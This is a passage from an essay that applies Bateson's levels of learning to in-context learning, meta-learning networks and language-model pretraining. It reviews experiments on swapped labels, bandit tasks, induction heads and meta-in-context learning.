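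Any learner uses surrounding events to determine the set of alternatives, as a dog does when it sees the harness, so the change the examples made to that set is not enough to count as Learning II. Learning II would be a change in how the model determines such sets from its prompts, and Liu did not look for one.

Liu's argument that the nonsense labels count against the view that models reason by something like Bayes's rule isn't convincing. Liu holds that a Bayesian learner should find varied nonsense uninformative, but eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too, and a careful reasoner asked to continue the list might well avoid "dog". The result therefore leaves open how close these models come to Bateson's player.

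### A formal definition of learning, and a large test

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approaches the matter through learning theory. The paper uses a variant of a standard definition, "probably approximately correct" learning. Roughly, a learner has learned a task if its error on new cases very probably stays below some limit, even when the mix of cases differs from the mix in the examples. Nothing in this definition says how the learner must store what it has learned. A frozen model with examples in its prompt can therefore qualify, and de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning.

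The conclusion does not answer Bateson's question, because the definition concerns success on new cases, not what changed in the learner. The Bayesian program could satisfy the definition, and so could a large enough table of stored answers. De Wynter's measurements are more useful for identifying the level, since they show whether a model's answers to the same kind of question improve with more examples.

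The experiments tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves led through a maze. De Wynter built the tasks from arbitrary symbols as far as possible, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of language. Each prompt contained 0 to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. Five per cent of the items had deliberately wrong labels, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95 per cent, and a higher score would have suggested that it had memorised test data.

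| Task | Best accuracy, averaged over models | Examples in the prompt | Best conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 100 | 72% |
| Judge a route through a maze | 63% | 50 | Not tested |
| Compute a vending machine's final balance | 16% | 5 | Not tested |

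Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and the best averages mostly came with 50 or 100. The conventional programs in the last column, such as one that copies the label of the most similar stored case, had an advantage because they could learn from 2,000 examples.

The wording of the instructions mattered less as the number of examples grew. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models performed poorly with few examples but came close to their normal accuracy in the longest prompts. The improvement must therefore have come largely from the examples, which supports the Learning I description.

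However, part of the improvement is of another kind. When the task was to complete a path through a maze, prompts without instructions gave an average accuracy of 9 per cent with two examples and 77 per cent with 100. De Wynter scored any answer in the wrong format as wrong, and such failures were common with two examples and no instructions. Some of the later gain must therefore come from models learning which answers were allowed. In Bateson's terms, the models learned the set of alternatives from the early examples, and only the rest of the gain came from choosing better within that set.

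In one of de Wynter's checks, every example in the prompt had the negative label, and GPT-4o still matched or exceeded its average accuracy with ordinary examples, but its results varied more. Liu's models were much smaller, had not been further trained to follow instructions, and worked from bare lists of examples, so the collapse Liu observed may be mostly a weakness of such models with such prompts.

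De Wynter is cautious overall, calling in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm, but limited" in the abstract for a 2026 conference. Accuracy differed by as much as 31 percentage points between closely related tasks, and it fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter expects newer models that reason at length before answering to do better. The poor transfer matters less for Bateson's levels than for learning theory, because a dog that salivates at the buzzer only in the laboratory has still undergone Learning I.

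### Swapped labels

Examples that contradict what a model learned in pretraining offer a stricter test. Kossen and colleagues gave models film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, and asked them to continue the pattern. The models did so more often than chance. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and more examples stopped narrowing the gap well before the prompt was full. Telling the models about the swap helped at first but then made no further difference. When the labels were the arbitrary letters A and B, the models learned either assignment equally well, more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than swapped ones.

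A strong starting belief cannot by itself explain why the models levelled off. Suppose the program in the Bayesian example began with a probability of 0.999 that X means 1. Each contrary example divides the odds by nine, so its best answer would change after four examples, and it would soon be nearly certain of the new meaning. The models had far more examples and still levelled off. What they learned in pretraining seems to limit how far the prompt can move them, however many examples it contains. This counts against treating them as ideal reasoners, but it is compatible with Learning I, which requires a corrected choice but not a complete correction.

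Researchers disagree about whether only large models follow swapped labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that swapping the labels in the prompt generally lowered large models' accuracy against the original labels but not small models', which suggests that only the large models followed the swap. Kossen and colleagues dispute that small models ignore swapped labels, because the small models they tested did change their predictions.

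Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights with up to eight examples, and reports that they overrode the usual meaning of a label at a rate of exactly zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, and no answer can match both. The share of answers that match the swapped labels is more informative. On one set of film reviews, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave the ordinary label about 90 per cent of the time without examples. After eight examples with swapped labels, 53 per cent of its answers followed the swap, which is a large but incomplete change of response.

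*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that models did badly when they had to learn swapped yes and no answers from the prompt alone. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found instead that all its models learned to answer "non-hate" where "hate" was correct, including some that don't rely mainly on attention to process text. The studies' tasks, models and prompt lengths differ too much to show which difference matters. None of the studies found that swapped examples had no effect.

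Kossen and colleagues also changed the labels partway through a prompt. They put ordinary labels first and swapped ones second, reversed that order, or alternated between the two at every example. All three prompts contained equal numbers of each kind, so the Bayesian program, which ignores the order of its examples, would give the same answer each time. The models began to adjust immediately after the switch, and they favoured whichever labelling scheme was nearer the end of the prompt. De Wynter found only small effects from reordering examples that all followed one rule, so position may matter mainly when examples conflict.

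A reasoner that thought the labels might change would also give more weight to recent examples, so the result rules out the simple fixed rule but not every version of Bateson's player. After the switch, the model changes its responses following correction, as Learning I requires. Each prompt contained either one switch or a switch at every example, so the experiment could not show whether relearning takes fewer examples after repeated reversals.

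## A network trained on many related tasks

The experiments with swapped labels did not show whether a model can get faster at relearning. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, engineers train a network to learn quickly by giving it a series of related tasks and adjusting its weights according to how quickly it masters each one. This is the clearest case in machine learning of two of Bateson's levels working together, although the match is again an inference from his definitions. It is less clear whether pretraining on text has the same effect, since nobody divides the text into tasks.

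### The inner and outer loops

Suppose that each task is a pair of unfamiliar pictures, one of which always brings a reward. The network chooses between them six times, finds out after each choice whether it won, and then gets a new pair. It needs a memory for this, so engineers often use a recurrent network, which feeds its activations from one step back into the next. In the inner loop, the weights W stay fixed while the network works through one task, and only the activations change:

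new activations = F(old activations, current input, last action, last reward; W)

The outer loop runs over the whole family of tasks. It adds up the loss from all T trials of a task, averages this sum over the family, and moves the weights against the slope:

L(W) = average over tasks of (loss on trial 1 + … + loss on trial T)

new W = W − r × dL/dW

The outer loop favours fast learning because the loss covers every trial. No network can beat chance on its first choice between two new pictures. Over six trials, a network that never adapts averages three mistakes, while one that acts on the first outcome averages half a mistake. Remembering which picture won in an earlier task doesn't help, because the next pair is new. Training can therefore lower the loss only by finding weights that make the activations better at learning within a task.

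In Bateson's terms, the inner loop is Learning I, and the outer loop, which corrects the way the inner loop learns, is Learning II. The outer loop's loss resembles Visser's second graph, which tracks improvement from experiment to experiment.

### Bandits and reversals

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks on many related tasks. Hochreiter and colleagues had done something similar in 2001, but their network received the correct answer to each previous step. Wang and colleagues gave their networks only the last action and the resulting reward. After training, they froze the weights and tested the networks on new tasks, resetting the activations at the start of each one.

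The simplest tasks were two-armed bandits, in which each arm pays out with its own probability and the player has to find the better arm without wasting many pulls on the worse one. The network trained on 20,000 bandits, with 100 pulls on each. With its weights frozen, it then lost less reward on new bandits than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy for this problem. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance, so it had been using the outcomes of its own choices, as Learning I requires. The reported scores average the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so a typical run would probably do worse.

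Another bandit had eleven arms. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the size of its payment identified the good arm (0.2, for example, meant arm two). A first pull on one of the ten brings 1.4 on average, and a first pull on the eleventh brings only 0.55. But over five pulls, a player who starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the good arm collects 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for a player who tries the other arms in turn until the good one appears. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then stay with the good arm.

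Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used similar networks to model the front part of the brain. One of their tests resembles a reversal series. The better arm stayed the same for 100 trials, and for another 100 the two arms swapped their chances of reward every 25 trials. They estimated from the frozen network's choices how far each outcome shifted its reward predictions. This effective learning rate was higher in the half with swaps, as it is in people doing the same task. A higher rate means faster relearning, as in the one-weight example.

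The learning rate for the network's weight updates during training was 0.00005, orders of magnitude below the effective learning rates it showed in the test. The network had therefore not simply copied the outer loop's way of learning. It had also trained on tasks whose volatility varied, so its weights already determined when it should learn faster.

The two loops can also learn in different ways. In a task with two stages, one action usually leads to state A and sometimes to state B, and the other action does the reverse. Suppose the first action leads to B and is rewarded. The outer loop's rule strengthens whatever action came before a reward, so it would favour the first action. The trained network tended to switch to the second action, which usually leads to B. Wang and colleagues caution that a learner without an explicit model of the task can produce the same pattern if it represents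 the situation well, and they suspect that their network worked this way.

In a further test, only one of two targets gave a reward at any time, and the two switched roles without warning. After a single outcome revealed a switch, the network also changed its prediction for the other target, before that target had appeared again.

### Harlow's monkeys

The example with pairs of pictures comes from an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949, seven years after Bateson described a very similar idea. Harlow offered a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food, and after six trials he replaced both with new ones. At first the monkeys were slow to settle on the right object, but after much practice they chose correctly from the second trial of each new pair. Bateson listed "set learning", from Harlow's name for the effect, among the terms for Learning II.

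Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated screen. The network looked at a cross in the centre, then turned towards one of two photographs, winning 1 point for the right one and losing 1 for the wrong one. The test used 1,000 photographs not seen in training. With its weights frozen, a successful network chose at random on the first trial and picked the rewarded photograph from the second trial on, whether or not its first guess had been right. In the later paper, they also trained networks on a version where the wrong photograph changed on every trial. These networks did just as well, so they were not relying on having seen both photographs before.

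In the 2018 experiment, only 14 of the 50 networks reached the maximum score, and the published learning curves average only those 14. Once these networks had risen above chance, they needed a median of 4,875 further tasks to get close to the maximum, with a range from 1,500 to 82,760. Harlow's records for the monkeys cover 312 problems. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the networks also had to learn to see and to keep facing the screen, but the curves have a similar shape, with performance within a task rising more steeply at each successive stage of training.

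The better the outer loop works, the more the trained network resembles Bateson's ideal game player, which he put at zero learning. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that a network trained this way approximates the best possible strategy for its family of tasks if it is flexible enough and training finds the best weights. But the bandit network performed worse than the Gittins index, so it still made errors of the kind that Learning I corrects.

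### The claim that networks gain nothing from reversals

These experiments weaken von Goldammer and Paul's claim that a neural network's relearning never gets shorter. But neither paper includes the exact test Bateson described, which counts the trials needed to reach a fixed standard over a series of reversals.

The frozen network might well give a flat count if someone ran that test. It can already respond to the first reversal about as quickly as the rewards allow, so it has little room to improve by the tenth. The improvement came earlier, while the outer loop was changing the weights, and the Harlow curves show a similar improvement. An experimenter would therefore find Learning II by counting from the beginning of training, but might find only Learning I by counting after the weights are frozen.

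The experiments also blur von Goldammer and Paul's distinction between data and instructions. The weights are data for the outer loop, as von Goldammer and Paul assumed, but they also act as instructions for the inner loop, because they determine how the network revises its expectations after a reward. A program that changes only its data has therefore produced a second learning procedure, with its own learning rate and way of exploring.

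This was possible before the 2007 claim. According to Wang and colleagues, the network that Hochreiter and colleagues trained in 2001 reached accurate answers faster and faster over a series of related problems, and could then improve on new problems with its weights held constant. Those problems were not reversals, so the 2007 claim may have been true if read narrowly. A defender could also reply that the machine did not change its algorithm on its own, since people chose both the tasks and the outer rule.

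### An inner loop that changes weights

In 2017, Finn and colleagues introduced model-agnostic meta-learning, usually shortened to MAML, in which both loops change weights. The inner loop starts from shared weights W and takes one or more ordinary gradient steps on a few examples from task m. The outer loop then adjusts W according to how well the adapted weights do on fresh examples from the same task:

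adapted weights = W − a × (slope of task m's loss at W)

new W = W − b × (slope, with respect to W, of the average loss at the adapted weights)

The starting weights may do badly on every task before they adapt, as long as they do well after a few steps of training on it. Calculating the second slope requires working out how a small change in W would alter the inner step, which involves second derivatives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes two variants that need less computation, first-order MAML and Reptile, which leave out the second derivatives.

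In the network with one weight, where targets of +1 and −1 are equally common, the outer loop puts the starting weight at 0, halfway between them. At a learning rate of 0.2, the weight comes within 0.1 of either target in eleven steps. Without the outer loop, a weight left at the old target needed fourteen steps to get that close to the new one. The speedup depends on the program returning the weight to 0 before each task. The learning rate is the same in both cases, so the speedup comes entirely from the starting weight.

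MAML's inner loop is Learning I by the same standard as ordinary training, and its outer loop is Learning II for the same reason as the recurrent network's. The two methods differ in where the inner loop stores what it learns, and therefore in what happens when the tasks change.

### When the new task does not fit

Bateson predicted that the wrong expectations would slow learning or prevent it, and the one-weight network shows the slowing. Suppose its family of tasks has targets of 0.9 and 1.1. The outer loop sets the starting weight to 1, which is within 0.1 of both. If the next target is −1, the weight needs fourteen steps to get within 0.1 of it, while a weight that started at 0 would need eleven. Training on the family therefore saves ten or eleven steps on the familiar tasks and adds three on the unfamiliar one.

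Wang and colleagues found a similar drawback in bandit tasks. In one family of tasks, the two arms' chances of reward always added up to 1, so each pull gave information about both arms. In another, the chances were independent. Networks trained on linked arms did better on linked arms than networks trained on independent ones, but worse on independent arms. The drawback appeared in every linked family the researchers tried.

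A wrong expectation could sustain itself here. An ideal learner might be certain that the two arms' chances of paying add up to 1, when in fact the right arm pays 80 per cent of the time and the left arm 90 per cent. If its first few pulls on the right arm pay off, it will conclude that the left arm is poor. More wins on the right will strengthen that conclusion, so it will probably never try the left arm, and it will miss about one reward in every ten pulls. Bateson's twitching dog is in the same position, because its success keeps it from discovering its mistake. Wang and colleagues did not examine whether their networks failed in this way.

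They compared networks with different training histories, whereas Bateson had in mind an animal that does worse than a naive one. An untrained frozen network could not serve as the naive learner, since nothing has given it a way to learn from rewards. So the results show only that the wrong training is worse than the right training, not that it is worse than no training.

The training tasks also don't have to match the test tasks exactly. Networks trained on linked arms with fairly distinct chances of reward, such as 25 and 75 per cent, did well across the whole range of linked arms, including the hardest case of 40 and 60 per cent. Networks trained only on that hardest case transferred poorly to the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that training only on hard problems may make the learned procedure rely more on what it already expects.

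A frozen recurrent network cannot correct a wrong expectation held in its weights unless those weights also allow for it being wrong. A MAML network can keep updating its weights on the new task until it recovers, as the one-weight network does in fourteen steps. In Bateson's terms, the frozen network may not learn at all, while the MAML network learns slowly.

### Expectations or tools

Researchers disagree about what such training puts into a network. One answer, which fits Bateson's account well, is an expectation about what kind of task comes next. In 2023, McCoy and the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (not the Griffiths who applied Bateson's levels to deep learning) used MAML to train networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. The training favoured simple rules, and the networks could then work out new rules from very few strings. They concluded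 that the networks had acquired a bias towards simple rules.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the training gives networks neural mechanisms rather than a preference for certain kinds of rules. They built 5,000 languages spread evenly over a scale of complexity and varied how often simple or complex ones came up in training. If the networks were learning a preference from the training mix, a mix that favoured complex rules should have made them generalise worse. They report that it did not, and that training on one language could help as much as training on all 5,000.

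The single language had to require a useful mechanism, such as counting. For example, if every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, the network has to keep count to continue a string correctly. Goodale and colleagues reassigned the symbols at random for each inner loop, so every task had the same rule with different symbols, much as Harlow kept the rule and changed the objects. Their networks were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that can learn to count. When they replaced these with GRUs, chosen because they can't count, the benefit disappeared.

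A counter is useful for any task that involves counting, including some that look nothing like the training family, so a mismatch between training and test may hurt performance less than the bandit results suggest. Bateson's definition covers both counters and expectations about which task comes next, since either one changes how Learning I proceeds. His explanations mostly concern expectations, however, and fit the bandit networks better than the counting ones. The evidence for counters comes from small networks and artificial languages, and the networks in the bandit experiments may have acquired both counters and expectations.

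### The network's own learning, or selection

A more basic objection is that the outer loop does not belong to the network. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) compares evolution with pretraining. He attributes a newborn gazelle's ability to run soon after birth to inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes, and he describes meta-learning as a way to acquire such a bias through experience. On this comparison, the frozen network corresponds to the newborn gazelle and the outer loop to its ancestors. Learning II would then belong to the lineage, as Learning IV does in Bateson's scheme.

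The comparison with evolution is weaker for the training steps. A gazelle's stumbles don't change its genes, whereas the network's mistakes change its own weights, and the same network goes on to the next task. In this respect it is more like Harlow's monkeys. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment by Hattori and colleagues that found both the slower and the faster loop inside one brain region. On a reversal task, learning from session to session depended on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, and learning within a session depended on the activity circulating there. The same animal did both kinds of learning.

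In the bandit experiments, the researchers did select among networks, training 100 and keeping the five best. A researcher who used those results to improve the training settings would be running a third loop. So it seems fair to count the weight updates as the network's own Learning II, and the choice among finished networks as selection by the researchers.

Even during training, though, the engineers did part of the work that Bateson assigned to the learner. They reset the activations at the start of every task, which marked where one episode ended and the next began, and in the bandit tasks they also gave the network the current trial number. A monkey gets a similar cue when new objects appear, but it has to notice for itself that the change matters. The network had more to work out in the bandit tasks with changing payouts, because its input didn't mark the stable and changeable periods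 and it had to infer them from its rewards.

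## Pretraining on text

In meta-learning, engineers separate one task from the next and choose tasks for which remembering old answers is useless. Pretraining does neither. The model predicts one token after another through a very large body of text, and afterwards it can both name the capital of Australia and work out from four examples that a ladder is "vo". Storing the capital is Learning I, by the same standard as for a network trained on one task. Getting better at using examples changes how later learning proceeds, so it is Learning II, provided that learning from a prompt counts as Learning I. Pretraining therefore seems to be both Learning I and Learning II, with the same weight updates producing both.

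### Pretraining as an outer loop

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The paper describes learning at two levels, though not in Bateson's terms. Pretraining is an outer loop, and the model's adaptation within a single prompt is an inner loop, which the paper calls "in-context learning". As in the bandit networks, the inner loop runs entirely in the activations. Calling the outer loop Learning II and the inner loop Learning I goes beyond the paper and relies on Bateson's definitions.

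Brown and colleagues tested the frozen model with no examples, with one, and with as many as fit in its 2,048-token prompt, typically 10 to 100. It correctly answered 64.3 per cent of a set of trivia questions from memory without examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with many. Most of that score must come from facts in the weights. On an artificial task, removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply in larger models. Learning II should produce faster learning from the same examples, but this comparison is between different models, not between earlier and later states of one model.

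*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) uses terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. The difference matters more in Bateson's scheme. If the examples only mark a familiar task, pretraining has given the model a set of tasks and the signs that distinguish them. That could still count as Learning II, because it changes which set of alternatives the model chooses from, but there would be no Learning I in the prompt for it to speed up. The two cases can overlap. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on how networks combine familiar parts in new ways, points out that a problem can be new to the inner loop (learning from the prompt) and familiar to the outer one (pretraining).

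Researchers disagree about which loop is inner and which is outer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the phases of training as inner loops and the developers' decisions about how to connect them as the outer loop. For prompting, it assigns the pretrained model to the inner loop and has the examples guide the outer one, which reverses the order in the GPT-3 paper. Under Bateson's definitions, pretraining must be the higher process, because it changes how the model uses examples, while examples in a prompt change nothing about pretraining.

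### One objective and two ways to lower it

During pretraining, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, and the loss on a text is the sum over its tokens:

loss on a text = −ln p(token 1) − ln p(token 2) − … − ln p(token n)

The pretraining loss has the same form as the loss for a bandit network, with tokens in place of trials, so a model that improves over the course of a text has a lower loss than one that doesn't. But the bandit network could lower its loss only by adapting, while a language model can also do so by remembering its training data.

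Suppose that "Lincoln" follows "Abraham" once in each of ten thousand documents, and that the name Tamsin Okoro occurs five times in one document and nowhere else. Storing "Lincoln" in the weights lowers the loss in every later document, while looking back through the text never helps, because each document contains the name only once. If the model gives "Okoro" a probability of 0.0001 at the first mention and can raise that to 0.5 at the other four by copying, its loss falls by ln 5,000, or about 8.5, at each of those four. Storing the name would not help, because the document does not come back. Brown and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from their data, which makes storing such names even less useful.

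Pretraining also leaves more of the punctuation to the learner. GPT-3 trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens. Where documents were shorter, the developers packed several into one stretch, separated by a special token, and did not stop the model from drawing on the earlier documents. The model had to learn for itself that this token makes the earlier text irrelevant, which in Bateson's terms means learning a context marker. Within a document, there may be no marker where one task gives way to another. A web page may run from a list of translated words into an argument about grammar, and only the words themselves show the change. In this respect, the model's situation is closer to that of Harlow's monkeys than the bandit networks' situation was.

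Deliberate training on tasks can still improve a pretrained model's in-context learning. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tuned a pretrained language model to learn from examples in its prompt, using 142 datasets divided into training and test tasks in seven ways. The tuned model learned new tasks from its prompt better than models without this tuning, including some with nearly eight times as many weights. Pretraining had therefore left room to improve the inner loop, at least in the models of 2021.

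### A sudden improvement early in training

If pretraining changes how a model learns from its prompt, the change should show up at some point in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in 34 models of various sizes and designs in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). At each saved stage of training, they measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The result resembles Visser's second graph, with stages of training in place of experiments.

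The benefit rose abruptly, from under 0.15 before about 2.5 billion tokens of training to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one (as a geometric average). Before the change, the ratio was below 1.2. In large models, the transition takes place in perhaps the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. It did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. Over the same period, the model formed induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word.

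The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement, since both might depend on some other development, such as the network learning to combine its layers. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 saved stages for their large models. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the models. They altered the attention heads so that each could take the preceding word into account without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise develop little in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models did so sooner. Disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit in small models made only of attention layers, but they did not run this test on their full-scale models.

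The improvement also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After the transition, the models predicted repeated phrases better but gave "Potter" a lower probability than before, because they now predicted "Dursley" again. A model that had never learned to predict repetition would not have made this mistake, so this is a case in which Learning II hinders.

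After the transition, the measure was about the same in models of very different sizes. This seems to conflict with the steeper learning curves that Brown and colleagues found in larger models, but the two groups measured different things. Brown and colleagues counted correct answers on particular tasks, while Olsson and colleagues averaged over all the words in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues also warn that models can keep changing while the score stays constant. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving as training continues, and it is probably harder to improve a better prediction by the same amount.

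The same sudden change is clearer in small artificial tasks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified network and found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length. Doubling the length would mean about four times as much training, so how soon this piece of Learning II appears depends partly on the input length, which engineers choose.

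### What the training data favour

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separates remembering from adapting. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight drawings with their labels and then a ninth drawing, and the network had to predict the ninth label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. In many sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find the label there.

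Two tests then showed which method the network relied on. To measure learning from the prompt, Chan and colleagues used characters never seen in training and randomly labeled them 0 and 1 in each sequence, so guessing would be right half the time. To measure storage, they asked for the label of a familiar character that was not among the eight, where a guess would usually have a 1 in 1,600 chance of being right.

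| Change in the training data | Learning from the prompt | Labels stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Stronger | Weaker |
| More kinds of character, each of them rarer | Stronger | Weaker |
| More variation among drawings of one character | Stronger | Weaker |
| A few characters very common, the rest rare | Weaker as the imbalance grows | Stronger, but only for the common characters |

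Giving each character several possible labels, but only one within any given sequence, also strengthened learning from the prompt. Ordinary language has all these properties to some degree. A rare name tends to appear repeatedly in one document and then not in others, and many words have different meanings in different texts.

In most of these experiments, the network did one kind of learning or the other. It did both when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the most common character appeared ten times as often as the tenth most common. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. With this distribution, the network stored the labels of the ten most common characters and still learned the labels of unfamiliar characters from the prompt, but it never stored the labels of rare characters. A single pretraining run can therefore produce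 Learning I about common things and Learning II about how to handle rare ones.

The design of the network mattered too. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, never did better than chance on the prompt test. Recurrent networks had acquired the ability in the bandit experiments, where they could not succeed without it. Here, without that pressure, only the transformers acquired it.

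### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran most of their experiments for 50 million. They made every sequence bursty, so the answer was always in the prompt and the network did not need to store any labels. Learning from the prompt emerged, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and the network slowly became better at recalling stored labels.

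This is the clearest evidence that weight updates can improve one kind of learning at the expense of the other. Loss of plasticity looked more like fatigue, but here the updates removed the network's ability to learn from its prompt by correcting errors on the training data. By Bateson's definitions, this seems to be Learning II of the kind that hinders learning.

Deeper networks lost the ability too. Wider networks lost it more slowly, as did networks trained on more kinds of character. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the loss altogether, but the network's memory for labels faded instead. Singh and colleagues suspect that looking back at the context and remembering labels compete for space in the activations that pass from layer to layer. They point out that looking back is imprecise because attention always spreads a little over the wrong items, so a network with enough training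 may do slightly better by remembering.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) explain more of this with a later experiment, reported in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used a two-layer network, 12,800 kinds of character, and only two labelled drawings in each prompt. The strategy that replaced learning from the prompt combined memory with the labels in the prompt. If the right label was missing from the prompt, the trained network did barely better than chance. If the label was there, even next to the wrong drawing, the network chose it 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two labels. In Bateson's terms, the network now used its weights to choose from a set of alternatives supplied by the prompt.

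The researchers also swapped the labels of two familiar characters within a prompt, which is a single reversal. At its peak, the network mostly followed the swap, but by the end of training it ignored the swap and gave the old labels. Training could not have corrected this, because the label in the prompt and the memorized label always agreed during training. This is almost exactly Bateson's point about doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

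Storing labels and reading them from the prompt also help each other. When the labels were reshuffled for every sequence, so that memory was useless, the network struggled to learn anything, although the same deliberate many-task training had worked for the bandit networks. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had finished training with fixed labels. Both methods use that layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it, but they differ in what the first layer contributes. Storing labels therefore first helps the network learn from its prompt and later displaces that ability, though this displacement is not inevitable.

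## A frozen model that learns across tasks

Pretraining changes how a model learns from its prompt by changing its weights. A frozen model might also improve at learning within a single prompt that contains several tasks in a row. If the model needs fewer examples for the fifth task than for the first, its way of learning has changed. Because its weights are fixed, the change must lie in the activations it computes from the earlier tasks. By Bateson's definitions this would be Learning II, again provided that adapting to examples in a prompt counts as Learning I.

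### Five tasks in one prompt

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect, which they named meta-in-context learning, in text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. In their first experiment, the prompt described five machines that each turned an input number into an output. The model predicted the output for five inputs per machine and was shown the correct output after each prediction. Each machine's rule was a straight line, y = ax + b, with a little noise and its own values of a and b. By default, GPT-3 tended to predict positive outputs that rose with the input, so the researchers chose lines that fell, with slopes around −2 and values of b around −100.

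The model's error shrank with each further example from a machine and with each further machine, though one more machine helped a little less than half as much as one more example. Before each machine, the researchers also asked the model to predict outputs for 20 evenly spaced inputs without any examples from that machine. At first its predicted lines sloped upward. After two machines they sloped downward, and after three, b had moved towards −100.

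The second experiment gave GPT-3 two-armed bandit problems, described as a gambler's visits to five casinos with ten choices in each. Every casino had a new pair of slot machines, labelled with random letters. In the first casino, GPT-3 did worse than a greedy player, which always picks the machine with the higher estimated payoff. After four casinos, it did as well as the greedy player and only slightly worse than the UCB algorithm.

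The bandit result is better evidence for Learning II than the straight lines. The first choice between two unknown machines is always a guess, so the gain must come from how the model used the outcomes. Before the first casino, GPT-3's estimates of a machine's payoff averaged 545 points. By the end they averaged 6.5, much closer to the true average of 0. A player who expects hundreds of points will probably see a win of 4 as a failure, while one who knows the scale can tell that the machine is fairly good. The model's choices also followed its estimates more consistently over the casinos.

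Many models did not show the effect. In the conference version of the paper, Coda-Forno and colleagues report that three smaller GPT-3 models did not learn the falling lines any faster from one machine to the next. Of five open models, mpt-30b showed the effect, but the Falcon and Llama 2 models did not. They speculate that training on longer prompts helps, since mpt-30b had a limit of about 8,000 tokens and the Llama 2 models had a limit of 4,096. GPT-4, which came out during the study, showed the effect on real-world prediction problems but did slightly worse than GPT-3 both before and after seeing the earlier tasks.

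### Faster learning, or more examples of one task

One could object that the five machines were a single task, because a learner that ignored the boundaries and fitted one line to all the data would also predict a falling line for the fifth machine. This is Bateson's problem of punctuation. Whether the machines count as one task or five depends on how the model divides the prompt, which may not match the researchers' headings.

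The experiments on real-world data don't remove the doubt. Coda-Forno and colleagues used 42 datasets with five data points from each, and most of the improvement was in the first guess, before the model had seen any example of the new task. The model had apparently learned the range of the answers. The gain was also larger when the new data points resembled those of earlier tasks, as one would expect if the model treated the old tasks as extra examples. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the benefit was again largest when the prompt held examples from two other subjects but none from the right one. Part of that gain may come from learning what form an answer should take.

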